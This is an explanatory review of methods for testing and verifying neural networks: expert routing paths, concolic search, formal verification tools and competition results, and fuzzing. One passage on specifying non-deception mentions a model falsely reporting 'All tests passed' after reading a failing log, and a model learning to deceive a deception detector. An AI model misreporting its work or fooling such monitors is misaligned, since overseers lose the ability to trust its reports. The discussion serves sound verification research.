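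*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) studies expert paths, the sequences of top-scoring experts that tokens pass through from layer to layer. A model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer has 16²⁴, or about 10²⁹, possible paths. The paths taken by about seven million tokens had a spread of 22.2 bits, equivalent to about five million equally common paths. The maximum for a sample of that size is 22.7 bits, reached if every token takes a different path. Because the measured spread is so close to this maximum, the model may well use many more paths on a larger sample.

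Another experiment by Gu and colleagues gives better evidence that a model can work with few paths. They took a variant in which neighbouring layers share a router and continued its training with only the 500 paths that had been most common early on. Its average score on a set of language tasks was 48.9%, compared with 48.7% without the restriction. With only ten paths, the score fell to 46.2%. This does not show that models trained without such a limit use only a few hundred paths.

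Unlike a ReLU neuron, a router can make the output jump. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when two experts tie for the last available place. A tiny change in the input can replace one with the other, and the new expert immediately gets the same share of the output as the old one had. If the two experts compute different things, nearly identical inputs get different outputs. Experts that are not chosen do not run, so a test gives no direct information about them, just as it gives none about code in a branch that a program skips.

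Expert paths also seem more meaningful than ReLU patterns. Ye and colleagues found that the colon took different paths through the layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B depending on whether it introduced something, separated hours from minutes, or marked a data type in Python code. In another model, the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning shared a path through the middle layers, while single experts handled unrelated concepts. These groupings emerged from training, so an auditor would have to work out what each path is for.

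A router can also choose badly. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the choices of Qwen3-30B-A3B's router in the last layer with 32 random alternatives for each token, using the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. On the 7% of tokens that were hardest to predict, the router's choice gave the correct token an average probability of 40%, while the best alternative gave it 61%. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since the best of 32 attempts will usually beat a single one. But the router's choice ranked among the top ten of the 33 options only 37% of the time, hardly better than the 30% expected from chance.

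Yoon and colleagues then retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. This changed the model's results on competition mathematics, so at least some of the errors came from a fault in that router, much like a wrong condition in a program.

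## Can concolic search find failures in a network?

Concolic search finds failures in small networks, including images that a network misclassifies after a single pixel changes. The method carries over from programs because fixing a ReLU network's activation pattern reduces the network to a set of linear constraints. Applying it to transformers takes more work because softmax has no such pattern. The largest network searched this way seems to have 15 million parameters. Researchers have not yet properly compared the method with gradient attacks, which change an input in the direction that alters the output fastest.

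### Linear constraints for one pattern

In the six-neuron toy network, neuron 5 is off for the input (0, 1). Suppose a tester wants a similar input that turns it on. Neuron 5 depends on neurons 1 to 3, and each of those could be on or off, which gives up to eight cases. Concolic testing considers only the case from the run it has just done, in which neurons 1 and 3 are on and neuron 2 is off. The new input then has to satisfy four constraints:

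- 4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so that neuron 1 stays on
- −2x₂ < 0, so that neuron 2 stays off
- −x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so that neuron 3 stays on
- 17x₁ − 2x₂ > 0, so that neuron 5 turns on.

The last constraint comes from the weights of neuron 5, which multiplies the output of neuron 1 by 3 and the output of neuron 3 by −5. The sum is 3(4x₁ + x₂) − 5(−x₁ + x₂) = 17x₁ − 2x₂. Neurons 4 and 6 do not appear because they are in the same layer as neuron 5 and cannot affect it.

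All four constraints are linear, so the tester can use linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution to linear constraints. Here the best solution is the one closest to the original input, (0, 1). If the tester measures closeness by the largest change to either number, that solution is roughly (0.11, 0.89).

If the constraints had no solution, the tester would know only that neuron 5 cannot turn on while the first layer keeps this pattern. Another pattern might still allow it. For example, the input (0, −1) turns neuron 5 on with the opposite pattern in the first layer.

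### DeepConcolic and its results

DeepConcolic, which Sun and colleagues presented in 2018 as the first concolic testing tool for neural networks, repeats this step many times:

1. Run. The tool runs the network on the inputs it has, at first perhaps a single image, and records every neuron's sum.
2. Pick a target. From a list of things that no test has done yet, such as turning on a particular neuron, it picks the one that an existing input comes closest to doing. It rescales the sums first, because typical sums can be ten times larger in one layer than in another.
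3. Solve. Linear programming finds the nearest input that meets the target while the earlier layers keep their pattern.
4. Check the distance. The tool keeps the new image only if it is close to an image whose label is known.
5. Check the label. If the network gives the two images different labels, the new one is an adversarial example.

DeepConcolic searches for new behaviour in the neurons and doesn't use the label until the last step, so the misclassified images it finds are a by-product of the search.

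Sun and colleagues tried the tool on networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs, with a time limit of 12 hours. In the main experiment, the tool targeted single neurons. When it kept the largest change to any pixel small, 13.9% of the tests for digits and 0.8% of those for photographs were adversarial examples. When it used a different search method to keep the number of changed pixels small, the rates were 0.5% for digits and 5.6% for photographs. The rate for digits was 26 times higher under the first setup than under the second, so these rates reflect the search as much as the network. The best examples had the smallest changes an image file allows. Some differed from the original in one pixel, and others changed no pixel by more than one brightness level out of 255.

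The networks had to be small. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues used the same approach on ten networks that recognize digits, each with 152 to 378 hidden neurons. A typical problem had about 1,000 variables and 3,500 constraints, and a laptop solved it in less than a second. Depending on the network and the type of target, 2.4% to 21.1% of the test pairs were adversarial. For photographs and for VGG16, a much larger image classifier, they replaced the solver with a gradient search.

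*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports demonstration runs on a clothing-recognition network with about 155,000 parameters. Ten rounds of linear programming took up to 15 minutes, even though the targets were all in the first layer of ReLU neurons. They produced ten new images, none of them adversarial. When the targets involved pairs of neurons, the problems grew to more than 100,000 constraints, and ten rounds produced three images, again none adversarial. A simpler search that alters individual pixels completed 100 rounds in under a minute and found four adversarial examples. These runs were too short to compare the methods fairly, but they show that solving for a target takes a lot of computation and may not change the label.

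One remedy is to search for a change of label from the start. Within one activation pattern, each class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the weights show which pixels matter most. Gopinath and colleagues used them to rank the pixels of the 3 that their network misclassified as an 8. Only one of the 784 pixels could change the label within the pattern. It ranked 21st, whereas a scan from the top left corner took 346 attempts to reach it.

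### Attention as a Python program

Hong and colleagues apply concolic testing to transformers with PyCT, a tool for Python programs. PyCT stores each number's actual value together with a formula for it, and records every comparison that involves such a number. They had to rewrite the transformers in plain Python because transformers normally run on libraries that process whole arrays of numbers at once, and PyCT cannot follow the individual steps inside those libraries.

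Most of the branches come from a safety measure in softmax. Softmax takes the exponential of each attention score and divides it by the total. The exponential of a large score can be too big for a computer to store, so the software first subtracts the highest score in the row from all of them, which leaves the shares unchanged. To find the highest score, it goes through the row:

```
current = scores[0]
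for score in scores[1:]:
    if score > current:  current = score
```

Each comparison is a branch. In the postage program, the two sides of a branch lead to different prices, but here both sides lead to the same formula for the shares, and the branch only records which token has the higher score. Reversing it moves a different token into first place, which may or may not change the label.

The solver cannot handle exponentials, so PyCT replaces them with their values from the current run, as a concolic tool replaces hash(y) with a number. Freezing the shares this way also has the benefit of making an attention layer's output a linear function of its input, much as fixing the activation pattern makes a ReLU network linear. But the ReLU formula is exact for every input with the same pattern, while the frozen shares are exact only for the input that PyCT has just run. An input that the solver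 finds may therefore fail to take the intended branch in a later layer.

To guard against such errors, Hong and colleagues run the original model on every new input and count only labels that really change. Every change they report is therefore real, as with DART. But running out of branches would prove nothing, because PyCT has simplified the constraints.

A toy model shows the whole process. Its input has two tokens, the numbers 2 and 1, and the model puts this input in class 9. PyCT replaces the 2 with a symbol v. Apart from a factor of 1/√2, which does not affect comparisons, the attention scores are:

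| | Score of token 1 | Score of token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row for token 1 | 3v² + 6v + 3 | 6v + 6 |
| Row for token 2 | 6v + 6 | 12 |

At v = 2, the scores are 27 and 18 in the first row and 18 and 12 in the second, so token 1 scores higher in both. PyCT now has two branches to reverse. Token 2 would score higher in the first row if 6v + 6 > 3v² + 6v + 3, or v is between −1 and 1. It would score higher in the second row if 12 > 6v + 6, or v is less than 1.

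Suppose PyCT reverses the branch in the second row. It has to keep the earlier decision in the first row, which rules out values of v between −1 and 1, so v must be −1 or less. The solver returns v = −3. On the new input, the scores in the second row are −12 and 12, and the model's answer changes from class 9 to class 8. Token 1's share in the second row falls from 98.6% to practically zero.

### Which branch to try next

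One run of a real model leaves far more branches than the solver can handle, so the order matters. Hong and colleagues estimate the influence of each neuron with SHAP, a method that compares the neuron's current value with its values on other images and calculates the effect on the output. The influence of a branch is the average for the neurons involved in it. Because branches late in a run have long path conditions that are slow to solve, the priority of a branch also depends on the length of its path:

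(1 − α) × log(influence) − α × log(path length + 1)

Setting α to 0 ranks branches by influence alone, and setting it to 1 ranks them by path length alone. Hong and colleagues tested several values on a two-layer transformer, with 100 images and half an hour for each. They also tried taking the branches in the order PyCT found them.

| Order | Labels changed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| As found | 56 | 468 seconds |
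| Influence only (α = 0) | 40 | 1,800 seconds, the limit |
| Both (α = 0.6) | 60 | 230 seconds |
| Path length only (α = 1) | 60 | 239 seconds |

Hong and colleagues emphasize that their combined ranking halved the median time, but it raised the number of successes only from 56 to 60. Ranking by path length alone did almost as well, and ranking by influence alone did worse than no ranking, so most of the gain seems to come from preferring short paths. Hong and colleagues also did not time the SHAP calculation, so the reported times exclude it.

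### 300 label changes against 75

The main experiment compared PyCT with differential evolution, a search that keeps a collection of candidate changes and repeatedly combines the better ones. Differential evolution uses only the model's outputs. Both methods had 900 seconds per image to change the model's label by altering one pixel, and they used the same 100 colour photographs for each of five models.

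| Model | Parameters | Differential evolution | PyCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one layer | 396,000 | 4 | 46 |
| Transformer, two layers | 397,000 | 8 | 54 |
| Transformer, eight blocks | 108,000 | 9 | 40 |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 21 | 85 |
| VGG16 | 15.0 million | 33 | 75 |
| Total out of 500 | | 75 | 300 |

PyCT succeeded in 236 cases where differential evolution failed, and the reverse happened in only 11, so chance cannot explain the gap. Network size was not the main obstacle, since PyCT did best on ResNet18 and VGG16, convolutional networks with many times more parameters than the transformers.

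Differential evolution was a weak baseline, though. It stopped making much progress before the 900 seconds were over, and Hong and colleagues suggest that it may have used up its allowance of model runs. More time would not have helped it. It also had no access to gradients, whereas PyCT benefited from them indirectly through the SHAP estimates.

The task was also narrow, because PyCT treated only one number as a symbol, a single colour value of one pixel. In the study of the two-layer transformer, SHAP chose the pixel. Giving that pixel random values changed the label in only 1% to 5% of tests, so choosing the right pixel was not enough. But an ordinary image file stores a colour value as one of 256 levels, so a tester could run the model on all 255 alternatives, probably in seconds for a model this small. Hong and colleagues do not report doing this. A solver should be most useful when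 many values can change together, since ten colour values already allow about 10²⁴ combinations. The experiment did not cover that case.

Hong and colleagues included images that the models had already misclassified, so some of the 300 label changes may have corrected a mistake. The count shows how easily the labels change, but an auditor who wanted to count new errors would have to leave those images out.

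### When a changed label is always a failure

In some applications, any change of label is a failure. A fair classifier, for example, should give two people the same label if they differ only in race, age or sex, whatever the correct label is. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, used PyCT to look for violations of this rule in 25 benchmark networks. Starting from up to 1,500 examples per network, PyCT found violations in 23. Fairify, which also relies on constraint solving, found violations in 19 with a limit of half an hour per network.

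Random sampling had given an estimated violation rate of 0% for four of the 23 networks. PyCT found a violation in each of the four, taking between 33 seconds and ten hours. This is better evidence for concolic search than the comparison with differential evolution, because it shows that the method can find failures too rare for random sampling to detect.

PyCT can also miss violations. For one network, it spent more than 14 hours going through all 1,500 examples and found no violation, although Fairify had found one. An auditor who had used only PyCT might have concluded that the network was fair.

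Huang and colleagues also built PyFair, which pairs two copies of a network. The copies receive the same inputs except for protected ones, such as race, and PyFair searches for a case where their results differ. It can therefore vary all the inputs instead of starting from a fixed person. They tested it on three versions of a network retrained with other methods to reduce bias. Retraining had cut the violation rate in random samples from 9.3% to between 1.0% and 2.6%. PyFair still found a violation in each version, though a single violation does not show how often the rule fails.

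If PyFair explores every path and encodes the network exactly, it can also prove that a network has no violations. Huang and colleagues tried this on five networks from which they had removed every connection to the protected input. That input could not affect the result, so the networks were fair in this sense, as anyone could see from the weights. PyFair proved this for two of them within the half-hour limit, one with two seconds left. It reached no conclusion on the other three, and Huang and colleagues name path explosion as the main obstacle.

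### Larger models and gradient attacks

Concolic work on networks has not gone much further. *ConcoLixir* (2026), a paper on testing Python programs, cites the fairness and transformer studies as the recent examples. Neither involves a language model, and Hong and colleagues leave larger image transformers to future work. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the language model with 128 experts per layer, is about 2,000 times larger than VGG16.

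Language models would also create many more branches. In a model that reads from left to right, each attention head scores every token against itself and all earlier tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, finding the highest score for each token takes about half a million comparisons in every head of every layer. Some of these comparisons would not depend on the part of the text that a tester wants to change, but a change early in the text affects most of what follows. The solver would also have to choose among whole tokens.

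Guo and colleagues see a more basic problem. A network lacks a program's explicit control logic, so it is unclear what a symbolic description of it should contain. Current tools mostly describe which neurons are on, but Guo and colleagues think concolic testing needs descriptions closer to what the network has learned.

The missing comparison with gradient attacks matters because they are the obvious alternative when a tester has access to the weights. Sun and colleagues did compare DeepConcolic with DeepXplore, a gradient-based tool that finished in seconds. DeepConcolic activated a larger share of the neurons, but they did not compare how many failures each tool found.

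A solver may sometimes find failures that a gradient attack misses, because a ReLU neuron that is off contributes nothing to the gradient. The gradient therefore doesn't show when turning that neuron on would change the label, but a concolic tool can search for an input that turns it on. To find out whether this is worth the extra time, researchers would have to run both methods on the same images, with the same permitted changes and time limit, and count the failures that only one method finds.

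## Can many activation patterns be checked at once?

A tool can check an enormous number of activation patterns at once by calculating which values each neuron can take over a whole set of inputs. This is the main method of neural network verification, which tries to prove that no input in the set leads to an unwanted output. The method is similar to merging and summarizing paths in a program. Verification tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but mostly for tiny changes to one chosen image. Somebody must also be able to describe the unwanted output mathematically.

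*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) asks, in general form, whether every input in a set X produces an output outside a set S of unsafe outputs. The most common example is local robustness, where X contains all images close to a given image and S contains all outputs that rank a wrong class highest. A tool can answer with a proof, a counterexample (an input in X whose output is in S), or "unknown".

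### Why no known method is always fast

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Such a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as many well-known problems for which every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

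The proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to make every clause in a list true by choosing which variables are true. A clause might be "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU neuron can evaluate it:

1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

If at least one of the three parts is true, the sum in the inner brackets is at least 1, the neuron is off, and the result is 1. Otherwise, the result is 0. A network that adds up the results for n clauses can output n only if some choice of values for the variables makes every clause true. Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A tool that could always tell quickly whether such a network can output n could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

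Real networks may be easier to check than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their tool, Reluplex, on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The 45 networks each have 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out failures between the tested points.

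Reluplex represents a neuron's values before and after ReLU as two separate variables, and at first it allows them to violate the ReLU function. It then fixes these violations one neuron at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, only after fixing the same neuron five times. After it had split on about 10% of the neurons, the rest often had only one possible state.

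One property required the networks to give "clear of conflict" a reasonably good score whenever the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total and used about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns of a single network. For another property, Reluplex found a counterexample, which confirmed an inconsistency that had appeared in simulations.

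### Bounds first, then splits

Most of the best current tools begin by calculating bounds and split only where the bounds are too loose. For example, a network might have one input, x, which lies between −1 and 2, and two neurons. Neuron A outputs max(0, x), neuron B outputs max(0, x − 1), and the network outputs A − B. The goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.2.

1. Bound each neuron separately. A outputs between 0 and 2, and B outputs between 0 and 1. The network's output is therefore at most 2 − 0 = 2. This is above 1.2, so the answer is "unknown".
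2. Keep track of x. Over this range, A is never above the line 2(x + 1)/3, and B is never below the line 2(x − 1)/3. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x and leaves 4/3, or about 1.33. The answer is still "unknown".
3. Split on B. If B is off, x is at most 1, so A is at most 1 and so is the output. If B is on, x is between 1 and 2, so A must be on too, and the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. The claim holds in both cases.

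The first bound is loose because it combines the highest value of A with the lowest value of B. These never occur together, since A is highest at x = 2, where B is 1. The second bound avoids most of this error, but it depends on a good choice of line. Lines below B with a slope of 0 or 1 are also valid but give a bound of 2 again, so tools adjust the slopes automatically.

The whole procedure is called branch and bound. In a larger network, the first round of bounds often shows that many neurons cannot switch anywhere in the input set. The tool replaces each of these with zero or with its plain sum and never has to split on it. When the bounds prove the claim for one case of a split, the tool drops that case and every pattern in it. Otherwise it splits on another neuron and calculates new bounds. No number of splits can prove a false claim, such as "the output never exceeds 0.9", but running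 the network at x = 1.5 gives 1, which refutes it. Many tools therefore search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof.

A bound covers a neuron's on and off states together, much as a merged copy of a program covers two paths. Merging loses no information, whereas a bound discards detail. This makes the bound fast to compute but sometimes too loose to show whether a failure is possible. A correctly calculated bound never rules out a failure that could happen, because it includes every value that can occur.

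Each split adds a constraint, such as x ≤ 1, that the tool has to use in the next round of bounds. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) does this without a slow linear programming solver. It multiplies each constraint by a number β and adds the result to the bound. Every β of zero or more gives a valid bound, so the tool can search for a good value and stop at any time. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the problem between splits. In some instances, this reduced the number of cases by 96%.

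### What the tools settled in 2026

Developers compare their tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU). It settled 3,164 problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

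SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It runs a gradient attack, calculates bounds, and gives up if neither settles the problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Part of the gap may be due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

The competition's networks vary enormously in size:

| Problem set | Network | What may vary |
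|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons, 13,000 parameters | Ranges of five flight measurements |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers, about 70,000 parameters | Every colour value, by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all 150,528 colour values |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | Every state the controlled system can be in, within fixed limits |

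VGG-16, with 15 million parameters, is the full-size version of the image classifier that PyCT searched. The vision transformers are tiny by comparison, and their designers simplified them further to make verification possible. The transformers correctly classify only about 60% of ordinary test images, choosing among ten classes.

A proof also depends on the tool being correct. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, compared with one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. Rounding can cause errors, because a tool's arithmetic can differ slightly from that of the software that runs the network. The organizers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

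### Why size alone is not the limit

The size of the input set can matter as much as the size of the network. In one of Katz and colleagues' experiments, Reluplex had to prove that a network's advice stayed the same when its inputs changed slightly. For the same network and flight situation, this took 6 seconds when each input could change by 0.01, and about four hours when each could change by 0.1. With a larger set, more neurons can usually switch between active and inactive, and each of those neurons may need a split.

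Training also affects how many checks finish in time. For VNN-COMP, Konstantin Kaulen ran 60,000 robustness checks with α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of them, although the classifiers had been trained to make their robustness provable. Two of the networks had the same design but were trained to resist changes of different sizes. For the network trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, 14.3% of checks ran out of time, compared with only 1.3% for the network trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, even though the second network's checks covered the larger changes. But the second network was less accurate, at 58% compared with 85%.

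Rewriting a network can make it harder to verify without changing its output for any input. Relusplitter, another of the competition's problem sets, takes a neuron that cannot switch and rewrites the network so that the tool has to deal with neurons that can. Symbolon does the reverse for programs, rewriting them to make the search easier. An auditor therefore could not tell how long a proof will take by counting parameters or linear regions.

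Memory limits network size more directly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard tools need to fit all the weights and bound coefficients on a single GPU. They adapt methods for training large models so that several GPUs can share the load.

### Summaries for groups of layers

Verifying a network in parts also saves memory. CoVeNN, the tool Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) present in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, cuts a network into consecutive groups of layers. It proves that the outputs of the first group stay within certain ranges, then assumes those ranges when it verifies the second group. If every step succeeds, the property holds for the whole network.

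The difficulty is to find ranges that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. In an example from the paper, the first group has two outputs:

| Step | First output | Second output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick bounds | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | True, but too wide for the second group |
| Sampled values | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | Probably too narrow to be true |
| Guess in between | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | Not provable |
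| Corrected guess | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | True, and narrow enough |

The failed attempt in the third row is still useful, because it shows by how much the tool has to widen the guess.

CoVeNN runs an existing verifier on each part. It proved 95 of 140 robustness properties with NeuralSAT and 59 with α,β-CROWN, while the two verifiers alone proved 14 and 11. When run alone, they failed mostly because they ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte GPU. The deepest network had 110 layers, and CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 properties after cutting it into three parts. That network has only about 706,000 parameters, far fewer than VGG-16. For 42 of the 140 properties, no tool in the study could reach an answer.

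These ranges are the closest thing in network verification to function summaries, and they save work in a similar way. But a function summary can be reused for every call to the function, while CoVeNN's ranges hold only for the input set it started from, so it has to compute new ones for the next image. The ranges also leave out how the outputs of a group depend on each other, the kind of information that made the second bound in the two-neuron example better than the first. And CoVeNN can only prove a property or return "unknown", so an auditor can't use it to find failures.

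### Attempts on language models

Some researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. Many use zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and a list of vectors, and each point in it is the centre plus every vector multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) describes the procedure in three steps: represent the inputs as a zonotope, enclose the possible outputs of each layer in turn, and check whether the final set intersects the set of unsafe outputs. Since the same multipliers carry through from layer to layer, opposite effects can cancel, as x did in the example.

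*ZonoGPT*, by Duong, Le and Nguyen (2026), is an attempt to develop a representation of this kind for large GPT models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for showing that a model's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. On GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, the method certified 20 of 50 samples for changes within a radius of 0.002.

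These certificates are weaker than the proofs in the competition because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen by experiment. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the samples, but tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model found wrong certificates. The tests found none with a factor of 2, though a finite set of tests can't rule them out.

The input set is also odd for a language model, because a neighbourhood that small probably contains no other text. So a certificate may not cover even one change of wording, and it covers only one of the many token choices in an answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B is also more than 200 times larger than GPT-2.

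### Stating the property

Even a perfect tool needs someone to define X and S. Robustness is popular partly because it avoids this problem. Like the robustness oracle, it only requires that images very close to a known one get the same label. But each proof then covers only the images near that one. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network, as PyFair does, but succeeded only on small networks.

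People can also specify the wrong property. One ACAS Xu property required that a network never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The violations turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, which may have been to turn.

A property can hold for the network without being the one that matters. Passengers and regulators care whether aircraft collide, which also depends on how the aircraft responds to the advice. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from a safety property of the whole system and derives a specification for the network from it. One proof shows that the network meets the specification, and another shows that the system is safe if the network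 does. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) identifies choosing suitable assumptions as the main challenge for this kind of reasoning.

The gap is wider for language. The safeNLP problems in VNN-COMP are based on an EU rule that chatbots must disclose that they are not human when asked. The designers took questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated variants with typos, different words and new phrasings. A language model turned each variant into a point with 30 coordinates, and the designers drew the smallest box around the points for each question. The tools had to prove that a classifier with 128 hidden neurons classifies every point in the box correctly.

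Such a proof shows that the classifier recognizes the question anywhere in the box. A user's new wording might fall outside the box. The chatbot is a separate system, and it might recognize the question and still give a false answer.

The claim that a language model is never deceptive has no formal statement to check. X would have to contain every conversation the model might have. S would have to contain the deceptive answers, but whether an answer is deceptive depends on the conversation. For example, "All tests passed" is true if they did, but a lie if the model has just read a log that shows they failed. A specification would have to express in numbers what information the model has and what its answer will lead the reader to believe.

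An auditor could instead train a second network to detect deception and try to prove that the model never triggers the detector. One of the competition's problem sets has this structure. A network generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from each picture, and the tools have to prove that the estimate stays close to the request. If the second network misjudges a picture, the proof can succeed even though the picture shows the vehicle at the wrong distance. A proof about a deception detector would have the same weakness, because a model that learned to deceive the detector would pass.

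## Does fuzzing carry over to networks?

Fuzzing needs a system that runs quickly and some sign that the system has failed, but no solver or formal specification. Researchers have applied it to neural networks since 2018 and found real errors. Fuzzers work well on programs because they keep every input that reaches new code, but this rule has no natural equivalent in a network. The best recent results on language models come from keeping the inputs that bring the model closer to one particular failure.

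### The fuzzing loop

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, called seeds, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection, which at first contains only the seeds.
2. Mutate. It changes the input at random, for example by replacing one character.
3. Run. It runs the program on the new input and records which branches the program takes.
4. Keep or discard. If the program took a branch that no earlier input had reached, the new input joins the collection. If the program crashed, the fuzzer reports the input as a failure.

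The last step lets small successes add up. For example, a version of the "bad!" program might check the four characters in order, stop at the first mismatch, and crash if all four are right. A random input has one chance in 4.3 billion of crashing it. A fuzzer that replaces one character at a time has about one chance in 1,000 of producing the b. An input with the b in place reaches the second check, which is a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input and can look for the a by changing it further. On average, the fuzzer needs about 10,000 runs to cause the crash.

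The same fuzzer can get stuck on the original program, which always checks all four characters and fails if three match. If it has already kept "bood" for its b and "gaod" for its a, it will discard "baod" because it has already recorded both branches, even though "baod" is one character away from the failure. Recording whole paths would solve this problem, but in a large program almost every input takes a new path, so the fuzzer would keep nearly all of them. As a compromise, LibFuzzer, a widely used tool from Google, also records how often an input takes each branch (Böhme and Falk, *Fuzzing*, 2020).

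Symbolic tools are far better than fuzzers at meeting exact conditions, such as the x = 10 that DART found in two runs. Fuzzers often do better in practice because their runs are so fast. Böhme and Falk's largest experiment used programs that can run more than 1,000 times a second, and at that speed 10,000 runs take at most ten seconds. Fuzzers can also detect bugs by watching for crashes, without needing to know the correct output. Google has run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since 2016. By 2020, they had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects.

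### The rising cost of new bugs

Böhme and Falk wanted to know how many more bugs a tester finds by adding machines. They fuzzed almost 300 programs with LibFuzzer and AFL, another popular fuzzer, using more than four years of processor time. The largest group had 263 open-source programs with 58 million lines of code in total, and they fuzzed each program four times for six hours at a time. Another group had 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability. They simulated the extra machines by dividing one machine's time by the number of machines, so a discovery that took one machine an hour counted as taking 60 machines a minute. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly.

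Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new discoveries. For vulnerabilities, a straight line fitted against the number of doublings explained more than 97% of the variation. Some programs fell below the line. On Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines covered no more in 45 minutes than eight did. However, adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same bugs again. Bugs that took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes to find would take 512 machines less than a minute.

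A simple model explains the pattern. If a random input triggers bug i with probability pᵢ, the number of bugs that n inputs can be expected to find is

S(n) = [1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ] + [1 − (1 − p₂)ⁿ] + …

with one term for each bug. Suppose a program has six bugs with probabilities of one in 10, one in 100, and so on down to one in a million. The formula gives 2.7 bugs for 1,000 inputs, 3.7 for 10,000 and 4.7 for 100,000. Each further bug costs ten times as many inputs as the one before.

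The effort needed rises this way only if some bugs are much rarer than others. If all six had the same probability, the fuzzer would find them at about the same time. The formula also describes a fuzzer that learns nothing from its runs, whereas AFL and LibFuzzer improve their odds by keeping inputs. The trend can also change, as it did in Böhme and Falk's three-month run on the program libxml2, where new discoveries followed one straight line for a while and then a steeper one.

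### Oracles for changed inputs

A network seldom crashes, so a fuzzer needs another way to recognize a failure. It also has to mutate inputs more carefully. A crash reveals a bug in a program even when the input file is scrambled, but nobody can say that a network is wrong to call a scrambled image a 3, because the image has no right label.

A metamorphic oracle checks whether the outputs for two related inputs are related as they should be. Slightly blurring a photograph of a cat should not change its label, whatever that label is. DeepTest, an early tool for testing self-driving cars, blurred and sheared images in this way (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018, *TensorFuzz*). The robustness oracle is a special case in which the change is very small. The tester still has to choose changes that preserve the meaning, and which changes do so can depend on the image. For example, rotating an image by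 180 degrees leaves a 3 recognizable but turns a 6 into a 9.

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that up to 98% of its tool's mutated images kept their meaning. Even at that rate, 200 of 10,000 tests would be invalid and could produce false alarms. A network that fails on 1% of the valid tests would produce only about 100 genuine failures, so somebody has to check the images before counting errors.

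Validity rules can contain mistakes. Huawei has published fuzzing code, based on DeepHunter, that rejects some mutations as invalid. In one version, if a mutation alters more than 2% of the values in an image, the code accepts changes of any size. If it alters fewer, the code requires each change to be less than 20% of the full range. This looks backwards, because large changes to many pixels are the most likely to ruin an image.

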